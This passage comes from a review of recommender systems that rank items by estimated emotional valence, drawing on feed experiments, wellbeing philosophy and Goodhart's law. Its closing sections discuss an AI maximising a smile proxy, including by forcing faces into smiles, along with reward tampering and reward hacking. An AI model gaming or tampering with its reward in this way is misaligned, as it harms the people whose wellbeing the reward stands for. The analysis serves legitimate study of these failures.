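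Likes had a correlation of 0.56 with interest, 0.53 with immersion and 0.51 with valence (how pleasant the feeling was). Valence therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in likes. A feed that maximised likes would tend to show pleasant videos, along with some that were interesting without being pleasant. The share of a video that people watched was most closely related to interest (0.52) and immersion (0.50), and less closely to valence, which fits the case of the television viewer who watches a distressing news report to the end.

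These figures come from videos that people happened to see, so they do not show what would happen if a feed ranked by valence. Each student also rated 20 to 30 videos at a time from memory, so a student who had pressed the like button might remember the video as more pleasant than it seemed at the time.

In this dataset, EEG improved valence predictions much less for the best model than for the weakest. The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked a viewing with a good outcome above one with a poor outcome, where guessing gives 0.5. Adding EEG raised the weakest model's score from 0.586 to 0.625, but the best model's only from 0.665 to 0.666. The EEG was also recorded during the same viewing whose rating the model was predicting. A recommender has to choose a video before the person watches it, when no such recording exists, so the practical benefit could be even smaller.

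### Experiments on social media feeds

Experiments on social media are far larger than any of the music studies, and they changed what people saw in daily life. They give a rough idea of how much changing a feed affects a person's emotions, although none of them measured bodily signals or chose posts to maximise an individual's valence.

*Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks* (2014), by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, reports the best-known experiment. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users without asking them individually. Software labelled a friend's post positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. Facebook hid a share of the positive posts from some users and a share of the negative posts from others. For control groups, it hid a similar proportion of posts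 at random.

The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own posts. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues argued that such small effects still matter on a network of Facebook's size, because they add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

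The effect on any one user was close to zero, though, and it was measured only in what they wrote. Someone who sees friends posting sad news may hold back a cheerful update out of tact, without feeling any sadder. Counting words also misses irony and negation, so the "happy" in "not happy" counts as a positive word. The experiment shows that a platform can change the emotional tone of what people write by filtering what they read, but the effect on their feelings remains uncertain.

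Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues asked people directly about their feelings in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025). Their ten-day experiment involved 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic actions, and the extension moved these posts down for some participants and up for others. Control groups kept their usual order.

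Participants who saw less of this material felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder, each by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale. Seeing more of it also increased anger and sadness at the time, while the rates at which people liked and reposted did not change significantly. This suggests that a platform could alter how people feel without any change in two of the signals it commonly tracks. But the extension targeted one kind of political post, chosen by its content, whereas a system that maximised valence would also have to deal with sad news from friends and other posts that users might want to see even though they hurt.

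The longest of the three studies, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), removed the feed altogether. Before the 2020 US election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran two experiments with about 35,000 users in all. They paid some people to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and compared them with people who did so for only the first week. The researchers surveyed participants about happiness, depression and anxiety.

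The emotional state of people who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations compared with the control group, and leaving Instagram brought an improvement of 0.041. If emotional states follow a bell curve, the Facebook effect would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. Exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook effect came mostly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect mostly from women under 25, but the researchers had not set out to test those groups.

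These figures don't necessarily limit what better ranking could achieve, even though removing a feed seems like the most drastic change possible. Deactivation takes away the pleasant parts of a platform along with the unpleasant ones, and people fill the time with something else. A feed that kept messages from close friends and dropped the posts that upset a particular user might help her more than having no feed, or it might help her less. Neither the deactivation study nor the other two can show which.

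### How long the effects were followed

None of these studies ranked items by a valence estimate for months. Participants in the Keio study listened to playlists for about 40 minutes, and Ehrlich and colleagues' longer session lasted about 50 minutes. Janssen and colleagues ran their trials for several weeks, using skin temperature as the target. Among the feed experiments, the contagion study lasted a week, the reranking study ten days and the deactivation study six weeks.

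Short studies may overstate or understate the effects of long use. Songs that cheer someone up in a laboratory may stop working once she has heard them 30 times. But a system might improve over months as it collects more data on what works for her on a bad day. To measure the long-term effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a valence-ranked service or an ordinary one for several months, and regularly ask both groups how they felt, including after the service had ended.

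## Where feeling good, getting what one wants and living well differ

A trial lasting several months could show that a valence-ranked service keeps its users feeling better, but not that they were better off, because people often have good reasons to give up some pleasure for something else. Supporters of the objective start from a different problem, which is that people's choices are a poor guide even to what they will enjoy.

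### The case for measuring feeling directly

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separate two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, which economists infer from those choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or painful the outcome is as it happens, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. Their example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he is equally willing to use either one. A recommender trained on his choices would rank the toasters equally, while one trained on a working pain sensor would learn to avoid the toaster that shocks him.

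People with normal memories make similar mistakes. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they held the other hand in for 90 seconds, with the water warming by one degree during the last 30. The longer trial included all the discomfort of the shorter one plus more, yet 69 percent chose to repeat it. Films showed the same pattern as the colonoscopies described earlier. Viewers moved a knob to show how they felt during short clips, and the average of their feelings at the most intense moment and at the end predicted their later ratings well (correlations of 0.77 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones). The length of the clip made almost no difference to those ratings.

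Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings affective forecasting. According to the research that Masthoff and Gatt summarise, people can usually tell whether something will make them happy or unhappy, but not how strongly or for how long. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) give two reasons: people underestimate how much they will get used to a change, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about at the time. People also make these errors about things that recommenders supply, such as music. In two experiments that Kahneman and colleagues cite, participants could not predict how their liking for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week of repetition.

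If memory and prediction both mislead people, a direct record of their feelings could help them choose. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would trace a person's pleasure continuously on a moving sheet. Kahneman and colleagues consider such measurement difficult but possible, and would accept bodily signals as well as self-reports. They say their method applies only where someone has already judged, on other grounds, that pleasure and pain are the right standard for the outcome.

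### When one more item isn't worth it

Temptation is another reason not to rely on clicks. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest hoped someone would take it away.

Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as her real ones. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self, and the time it takes would be worth W if she spent it elsewhere. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. Once she has had enough, impulse carries her on to the next item with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". These extra items give her nothing, and each costs her W. The expected results of a visit are:

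session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0. She watches five items on average and gains 5. The platform could lengthen her visits to eight items by showing videos that hold her considered interest for longer, which would raise q to 0.875 and her gain to 8. It could also reach eight items by showing more moreish videos, which would raise p to 0.75 but lower her gain to 2. The session statistics are the same in both cases. If the platform continued to raise p, her visits would reach ten items at p = 0.83, where she gains nothing. Beyond that point a visit leaves her worse off, so she stops coming. In the model, maximising session length by raising moreishness alone leaves the user with no benefit, even if the platform sincerely wants to please her.

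If more tempting videos are also more valuable, some increase in moreishness, p, can help the user before further increases harm her. Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate these quantities for real users, but their theoretical model explains how someone can use an app for hours and then delete it.

A valence estimate could sometimes distinguish the two cases, because a viewer who has had enough may feel flat or irritated. But tempting items are often pleasant while they last. The estimate also leaves out W, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing, which no sensor on her body can measure. If a mildly amusing video delays her sleep by an hour, the reading during that hour is still mildly positive.

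### What Twitter's users felt and what they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether a feed ranked by engagement gives people what they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and reported how happy, angry, sad and anxious each tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

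The algorithm's tweets raised anger by 0.27 standard deviations, happiness and anxiety by 0.12 each, and sadness by 0.09. Among political tweets, anger rose by 0.37. The researchers had expected people to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. The algorithm's tweets also made people feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side.

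People wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased time spent on the site. The algorithm therefore did better on time spent, but its political tweets did worse on people's feelings and stated wishes. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred a selection that made them both angrier and happier, a combination that a single valence score would describe badly.

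The audit supports the complaint about engagement, but it captured one moment for each person, its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they had to judge tweets they might have scrolled past. It also doesn't show that ranking by valence would be the best remedy, since the researchers found the problem with political tweets by asking people what they wanted, without any sensor.

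### Choosing against expected happiness

If people wanted only to be happy, any choice that didn't maximise their happiness would be a mistake of memory, prediction or self-control. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* by surveying 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 adults in a national telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. One of the 13 scenarios offered a choice between a job paying $80,000 with about 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 with about 6 hours. Most versions of the survey asked people both which job would make them happier and which they would choose.

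The two answers agreed 83 percent of the time on average, but agreement ranged from below 50 percent to above 95 percent depending on the scenario, the group and the wording. It was lowest in scenarios that resembled what students considered important decisions in their lives. Of the other consequences the researchers asked about, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status helped most to explain choices beyond the person's own happiness. Expected happiness was still by far the best single predictor.

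Careless answers could explain some of the disagreement, but both results held when the researchers accounted for this by giving some people the same survey twice, weeks or months apart. Someone who chooses the better-paid job while expecting it to make her less happy may be pursuing something else she values, such as security for her children. She may also be giving money too much weight because it is easy to count, as other psychologists have argued. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations, and the choices were hypothetical.

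Benjamin and colleagues found that questions about life satisfaction predicted choices better than questions about happiness did. They did not test moment-to-moment feelings, which are what a valence-ranked system tries to estimate. Those feelings reflect how a person judges her life as a whole even less than answers about happiness do, so they may well predict important choices less accurately than either survey question.

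### Housework on a good day

People also spend much of their time on things that lower their mood. In *Hedonism and the choice of everyday activities*, Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues (2016) used a French-language phone app to ask people at random times how they felt, from 0 to 100, and which of 25 activities they were doing. The main analysis covered 28,212 people who had answered at least two consecutive questionnaires within 12 hours.

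Mood tended to fall after housework, commuting, working and queuing, and to rise after sport, time in nature and conversation. The researchers report that people turned to the mood-raising activities when they felt bad and took on the mood-lowering ones when they felt good. They estimate that someone at 10 on the mood scale on a Sunday morning had a 4.32 percent chance of being out in nature that afternoon, compared with 2.08 percent for someone at 90. The chance of doing housework was 4.43 percent at 10 and 5.64 percent at 90. The researchers call this pattern "hedonic flexibility", meaning that people seek quick relief when they feel bad and are free to pursue longer-term goals when they feel good.

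If this is right, a system that always raises valence would use up the moods in which people get difficult things done. But the finding is uncertain because the regression holds constant the mood people reported after the activity, which can produce the pattern by itself. Suppose sport always adds 10 points to people's mood, not playing leaves it unchanged, and people decide whether to play by tossing a coin. Among those who end the afternoon at 70, the ones who played must have started at 60 and the ones who didn't at 70. A low mood then appears to lead to sport, although it had no influence. In the same way, a good mood appears to lead to housework if housework lowers mood. *Savoring the present* cites other studies with a similar pattern, including one in which people sought pleasant company when they felt bad and preferred solitude when they felt good. An experiment that changed people's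 moods and then recorded what they did would be a better test, and Taquet and colleagues call for one.

The fall in mood after useful activities does not depend on that regression. Whether people do the dishes because they have to or because they want a clean kitchen, a ranking based on the next mood reading would put the dishes near the bottom.

### Wanting to feel something other than pleasure

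Even when people consider only their emotions, they don't always want the most pleasant ones. In *The secret to happiness*, Tamir, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) surveyed about 2,300 university students in eight countries on which emotions they felt and which they wanted to feel. Students whose emotions were closer to the ones they wanted tended to be happier, even if they wanted to feel pleasant emotions less, or unpleasant ones more, than they did. An example may be someone who reads about cruelty and thinks she should be angrier than she is.

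The pattern remained when the researchers accounted for how much of each emotion people felt and wanted. But a survey taken at a single point in time cannot show that closing the gap makes people happier, since happier people may find it easier to accept the emotions they have. Mad in America's *More to Happiness Than Feeling Good, Study Finds* adds that the study covered a limited number of emotional categories.

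In *Should people pursue feelings that feel good or feelings that do good?*, Tamir and Ford asked people how much anger and happiness they wanted in general, in confrontations and in collaborations. People who generally wanted more happiness and less anger had greater wellbeing, which supports the valence objective. But in confrontations, where anger can be useful, people who wanted more anger had greater wellbeing. A system that estimates only valence cannot distinguish useful anger from pointless anger.

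Cultures also differ in how much happiness people consider ideal. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* concludes from cross-cultural data that people do not universally wish to maximise happiness, and that many societies do not rank it among their highest values. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. In *Feeling right is feeling good*, De Leersnyder, Kim and Mesquita (2015) compared people's emotions with the average pattern in their culture for the same kind of situation. In samples of 30 European Americans, 80 Koreans and 266 Belgians, a closer fit was associated with greater wellbeing in some situations. A company that set one valence target for every country would therefore be applying one culture's ideal to all of them.

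Aiming at happiness may also reduce it. Iris Mauss and colleagues reported in 2011 that people who valued happiness very highly were often less happy. In an experiment, they led some participants to value happiness more, then showed everyone either a happy or a sad film clip. Those participants responded less happily to the happy clip than the others did, apparently because they were disappointed not to feel better. They had no such reason to be disappointed when watching the sad clip.

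Later results are mixed. *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness* replicated the link with depression and loneliness outside North America. *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness* examined three measures of wellbeing in Spanish women and found a link with only one, negative emotion. Both papers distinguish straining to feel happy from arranging one's life around activities that tend to be enjoyable, which does not seem to do the same harm. The problem would therefore arise mainly in an app that showed users a daily happiness score and urged them to improve it. An app that ranked songs by expected pleasure, without drawing users' attention to their happiness, would be closer to arranging enjoyable activities.

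### What a reading at one moment leaves out

A widow who looks through photographs of her husband will probably cry. A system that optimises for positive emotion would learn to stop showing her the photographs, although she may value the sadness as part of still loving him. Similarly, a voter may need to know about a failing hospital even though the facts are distressing. A person may also feel worse after a bleak novel or a harrowing film, and still consider it one of the best things she read or watched that year.

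Learning and effort are often unpleasant before they are rewarding. A beginner at the violin hears every wrong note, and her valence estimate would be higher if she watched a video of someone else playing instead of practising. Some benefits of practice, such as being able to play with friends, come years later. She may also value the skill apart from any pleasure it brings.

A measure of users' own emotions leaves out effects on other people. In the Twitter audit, the posts the algorithm selected improved users' view of their own political side and worsened their view of the other. If a post that mocks opponents cheers up its readers, a system that measures only the readers' feelings will count it as a success, regardless of its effect on the people it mocks.

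Surveys can capture some of this difference by asking a second question. In *Two edges of the screen*, a study of phone use, people reported how happy they felt and how worthwhile they found what they were doing. The two answers can differ for the same activity, such as using social media to talk to a colleague. But both questions concern the user's own view at that moment, so neither measures her effect on other people.

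### One score for a whole evening

A system that tracks valence for hours has to combine the readings into one score, and how it combines them can reverse the ranking. The table gives invented hourly valence estimates for three evenings.

| Evening | Hourly estimates | Average | Highest point | End | Average of highest point and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
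| Early thrill | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Slow climb | −0.3, 0.0, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

The steady evening has the best average, the early thrill has the highest point, and the slow climb has the best ending. The last column approximates how people tend to remember an experience, so the slow climb would probably get the best rating the next day, although it gave the least pleasure overall.

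Kahneman and colleagues argue that the total value of an experience is the sum over time of each moment's value. They derive this from three principles: adding a neutral period to an experience changes nothing, making any moment more pleasant never makes the whole worse, and replacing one part with a better part improves the whole. The order of the moments therefore doesn't matter, so playing the slow climb backwards would give the same total, despite its miserable ending. To the objection that order can change how a moment feels, they reply that the measurement of that moment should already include the difference.

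Whether a system maximises the sum or the average also affects when it would end a session. If the steady evening continues for a fifth hour at 0.2, the sum rises from 1.6 to 1.8 while the average falls from 0.40 to 0.36. A system that maximises the average would therefore stop after four hours, while one that maximises the sum within the app would continue as long as each hour was even slightly pleasant, because it doesn't count what the user would have enjoyed elsewhere.

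### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three kinds, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonism holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire-satisfaction theories hold that it goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for her even if she neither enjoys nor wants them.

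Suppose a songwriter's brother sends her an admiring letter every week, each time posing as a different stranger. The letters delight her, and she never finds out. According to hedonism, her life is as good as if the admirers were real, because it feels the same to her. A desire theorist would say she wanted real listeners and didn't get them. An objective-list theorist would say she lacks an achievement and relationships that she believes she has.

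The best-known argument against hedonism is a larger version of this case. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing that everything was real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not just experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to live in contact with reality. If so, something matters to them besides how life feels from the inside.

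Hedonists reply that people may refuse because they imagine the machine breaking down or worry about leaving their families, even though they are told to ignore such problems. People may also dislike any drastic change. To test this second explanation, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students in a 2010 study to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. When students were told nothing about their real lives, roughly half chose to stay. Attachment to the familiar therefore explains part of the refusal, but the other half still wanted to leave a life that felt fine for an unknown one.

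Hedonists can also reply that wanting something does not make it good for you. People could value contact with reality because it usually leads to pleasure, and keep wanting it in the rare case where it doesn't. This defends hedonism against Nozick, but it requires the hedonist to say that people's considered wishes about their own lives are often mistaken. Benjamin and colleagues note that thought experiments like Nozick's concern extreme situations and a broader idea of happiness than surveys measure, so agreeing with Nozick would not by itself explain why someone chose the better-paid job.

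The other theories have difficulties too. People can want things because of false information or persuasion, and a recommender can itself change what they want. Many desire theorists therefore count only what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts. An objective list avoids that problem, but someone has to decide what goes on it, and a company that ranked films by how much they add to users' knowledge would be imposing its own view of a good life.

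### Why a hedonist could object as well

Hedonism concerns the pleasure in a whole life, so a hedonist need not maximise pleasure over the next few minutes. For example, a learner might take 100 language lessons, each of which lowers her valence by 0.2 compared with the entertainment she would otherwise choose. Afterwards, she has 300 conversations that each raise it by 0.3. The lessons lower her total by 20 units and the conversations raise it by 90, so she gains 70.

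A system that looks only at the next item would never suggest the first lesson, and even one that plans ahead might not. If each lesson or conversation is one step and the discount factor is 0.99, the discounted loss from the lessons is 12.7 units, while the discounted gain from the conversations is only 10.4. Kahneman and colleagues give early and late pleasure equal weight because discounting favours anything with immediate benefits and long-term harms.

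A hedonist would also compare each recommendation with what the person would otherwise do. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) build this comparison into a system that suggests places to go. They define net utility as the benefit of an outing minus the time and money spent on travel. Under their first rule, the system suggests an outing only if the probability that its net utility is at least zero exceeds a threshold. Under their second, it suggests the outing only if the estimated gap between that outing and the person's best available option is small. A famous restaurant across town might pass the first rule but fail the second because the person would have been much happier at a nearby café. If no outing passes, the system makes no suggestion.

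Few recommenders can withhold a recommendation, and this option would be a natural addition to one that targets valence. Uğurel and Yabe tested their rules on simulated travellers, whose preferences the researchers had to specify themselves.

### Letting people name the feeling they want

A recommender could instead let users choose the target emotion, as Hasan and Bunescu's text-based system does. The widow could then ask for the photographs of her husband. This fits the finding by Tamir and colleagues that people are happier when they feel what they want to feel. Letting users choose also accommodates cultural differences better than a fixed target does.

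The evidence for such systems is still indirect. Several of the music players described earlier could move listeners towards a chosen state, such as energised or calm, but none of the experiments on them compared people who named their own target with people whose valence the system maximised. A useful trial would make this comparison over several weeks, then ask both groups whether they were glad of how they had spent the time.

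Asking people to name the feeling they want also has some of the problems of relying on their choices. A person who mispredicts her feelings may name one that disappoints her, and a depressed listener may ask for music that keeps her depressed. A viewer's wish may change halfway through a film, when stopping to ask would spoil it. Emotional targets also can't describe goals that aren't feelings, such as understanding a war or becoming a better cook.

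### Asking for a judgement on reflection

The other alternative is to ask people, when they are not being tempted, whether an item was worth their time or whether they want more like it. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) recommends surveys and structured prompts for this, because clicks mostly reflect fast reactions. In *System 2 Recommenders*, Kording proposes a university programme to build prototypes around people's long-term goals, but has no results yet.

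In a small test within the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets each person had judged and kept the ten that scored highest on stated preference. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. Compared with Twitter's own selection, these ten tweets made people feel happier and less angry, sad and anxious. They were also less partisan and less hostile towards political opponents. In this case, ranking by stated preference also improved reported feelings, even though it did not target them.

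The drawback was that the new selection reduced partisanship almost entirely by showing fewer tweets from the other side, and reduced hostility by showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. An earlier Facebook study by Amanda Agan and colleagues had found, by contrast, that ranking by stated preference reduced bias towards people's own racial or religious group. People may endorse political favouritism on reflection. Milli and colleagues also tried a variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to opponents, which greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more of their own side.

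This result came from recalculating existing answers, and nobody used the new feed. The choice was also limited to about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked for engagement. A platform would have millions to choose from, including civil posts from the other side that readers might welcome.

Reflective answers have their own biases, because they depend on mood as well as memory. Masthoff and Gatt describe an experiment in which shoppers who had just received a small gift rated the performance of their cars and television sets more highly than other shoppers did. A service could therefore raise its ratings by asking users just after something cheerful. People may also answer as the person they would like to be, for example by asking for documentaries they never watch.

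In practice, platforms have few such answers. Milli and colleagues point to two ways round this. One is to use engagement data only to the extent that it predicts what people say they want. The other is to look at when people return to a platform, on the theory that returning is a more deliberate decision than watching the next video. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues supports the second idea, since in it the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But people also open apps out of habit, and in the model a user keeps returning until her benefit has fallen to zero, so the signal may change only when she is about to leave.

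## Why a valence measure fails when it is optimised

Even if a recommender should give people as much pleasant feeling as possible, it cannot rank items by feeling itself. It has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for feeling, such as a valence estimate. That estimate may be a fair guide to how people feel about most songs and films but a poor guide to how they feel about the few that score highest on it.

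### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart described the problem, now known as Goodhart's law, in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give the popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

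In regressional Goodhart, a system that picks items with high readings also picks items whose readings are too high by chance. A song's highest reading depends partly on how much the listener enjoyed it and partly on chance, such as whether her forehead happened to be relaxed. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are related differently at extreme values than at ordinary ones. Suppose that, among the songs a listener usually plays, she most enjoys the ones that slow her pulse. A system that searched for the slowest possible pulse might settle on a track that puts her to sleep. Instruments can also become inaccurate near their limits, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design speed.

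Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated, but acting on the proxy does not improve the goal. Suppose a listener is happier at weekends, when she also plays party songs. Her readings are high during party songs because of the weekend, so the same songs may do nothing for her on a Monday. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so length is correlated with quality, but a system that selects for length gets longer answers that are no better.

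In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure. If a streaming service paid musicians according to listeners' valence estimates, some would learn which sounds raise the estimates and add them to every song. Manheim and Garrabrant compare adversarial Goodhart to a possibly untrue story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras until people began breeding them for the money.

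### The best of 1,000 songs

A calculation shows how large the regressional Goodhart effect can be. A system estimates one listener's valence for each of 1,000 songs and plays the song with the highest estimate. The estimates and her true valence both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them is 0.5, which may be too high for a single reading from one person.

The highest of 1,000 estimates is about 3.2 on average. Her expected feeling is the correlation times that estimate, which is 0.5 × 3.2, or about 1.6. She enjoys the song much more than a typical one, but only half as much as the estimate suggests.

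Now suppose that 10 of the songs raise the sensor reading by 3 without making her feel any better. The highest reading among those ten would otherwise be about 1.5, so the increase brings it to about 4.5. The highest among the other 990 is still only 3.2. The system therefore picks one of the ten about 97 percent of the time, and her expected feeling falls to about 0.8.

Ten of the 1,000 songs have halved the benefit but lowered the correlation across the whole catalogue only from 0.50 to 0.48, so a standard accuracy test would barely show the problem.

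These figures assume that feelings and estimates are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and average feeling rises in a straight line with the estimate, even at the extremes. The figures also assume that songs vary independently and that the ten special songs are otherwise typical.

The shape of the errors matters most. When the errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that a higher reading always means a higher expected feeling. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this can stop being true when the errors have a long tail, meaning that very large ones are less rare. Optimising the measure further may then do nothing for the true goal, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law, or harm it, which they call the strong form. The ten songs are a crude example of such a tail. If they also lowered her feeling by 1, the system's top choice would leave her slightly worse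 off than a random song.

### Items that might raise the reading

The ten songs are invented, but real items might behave like them. The following are hypotheses about what a valence-ranked system would find.

Some videos may prompt polite smiling, for example because a presenter smiles at the camera or an audience laughs on the soundtrack. A system that measures smiles would score these videos as pleasant even if the viewer was bored. The headset study found that the muscles used in smiling can also respond to unpleasant videos.

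If an EEG decoder has learned to detect recognition, as could have happened in the Keio earphone study, familiar songs may raise its valence estimate. This error would be harder to spot than a polite smile.

Music that makes people tap, nod or dance may also affect the measure, since movement changes readings from the wrist and scalp. If people in the training data moved more during songs they enjoyed, the model could learn to treat movement as a sign of pleasure. A march or an exercise track might then outrank a slow song that the listener loves but sits still for.

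Researchers could test all three by choosing items of each kind and asking people how they felt. If, compared with ordinary items, these items raised the readings more than they raised reported pleasure, the hypothesis would be right.

### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on smiling faces

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, started a well-known argument about AI by proposing to build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, rewarding them for human happiness and penalising them for human unhappiness. Hibbard saw some of the danger and warned against reducing these values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die.

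Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, criticised the proposal in a draft book chapter, asking whether a superintelligent machine with these values would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) argued that by the time anyone could build such a machine, it would recognise human expressions better than any person, so tiny pictures would not deceive it. He added that he had already moved beyond fixed recognition in his 2004 design, in which the machine keeps learning what happiness looks like and people's agreement reinforces what it learns.

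Yudkowsky later answered that a smiley face seems an obvious mistake only to someone who already knows what the machine is for. Photographs of smiles and frowns don't show how to classify something nobody had imagined when they were taken. He also argued that perfect recognition would not be enough, because a powerful machine could force people's faces into permanent smiles.

Hibbard's position on recognition has held up fairly well. Current models learn from examples and can easily distinguish a drawing of a face from a happy person. But the argument about forced smiles does not depend on a recognition error. The machine would correctly detect that the people were smiling, and the only error would be treating a smile as happiness.

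By 2015 Hibbard had come much closer to Yudkowsky's view. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) warns that a simple instruction such as "maximise profits" could have very harmful effects, and credits Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of such warnings. Hibbard also argues that designers must prevent the source of a machine's reward from being corrupted. He proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another, so that a machine gains nothing by altering the people who judge it. His design no longer relies on a fixed recogniser of happy expressions.

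A recommender that can only choose items has far less power than the machines in this argument. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes exploiting flaws in a reward from tampering with the reward process, which can mean changing the program that calculates the reward or interfering with the information it receives. A recommender cannot rewrite its valence model or physically force viewers to smile. It can still find items that produce smiles without happiness, and a video that asks viewers to grin at the camera would come close to interfering with the sensor's input.

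The catalogue also limits the damage, since the system can only play items in it. A system that generates new music or video, such as MindMelody, can search many more possibilities, including ones no musician would have made. Either kind of system might also raise its score by changing the person instead of the reading.

### When no choice of policy can mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows how rarely a crude proxy is safe, where "safe" means that improving the proxy never makes the true goal worse. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies, or rules for choosing items, where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. They are "unhackable" if no such pair exists.

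Even a proxy that ranks every item correctly can be hackable. In an invented example, songs A, B and C give a listener feelings with valences of 3, 2 and 0, and a system estimates these as 3, 1 and 0, which keeps the order right. A policy that plays A or C with equal probability has an average estimate of 1.5, while a policy that always plays B has an estimate of 1. The system therefore chooses the mixed policy, although the listener's average valence is 1.5 under that policy and 2 with B.

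The theorem covers settings with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable and the expected reward depends only on the current state and action. The set of available policies must contain an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy along with every policy that differs from it by small changes in the action probabilities. If a proxy and the true reward are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same value, they must rank all the policies in exactly the same order. In the example, the feeling for B lies two-thirds of the way from C's to A's, so the estimate for B would have to as well.

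Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds if the system considers only policies close to the best according to either reward, or only almost deterministic policies. It does not hold for a finite list of policies. If the system could only ever play A, B or C, without mixing them, a proxy that scored A at 1 and both others at 0 would fail to distinguish B from C but would never reverse a preference.

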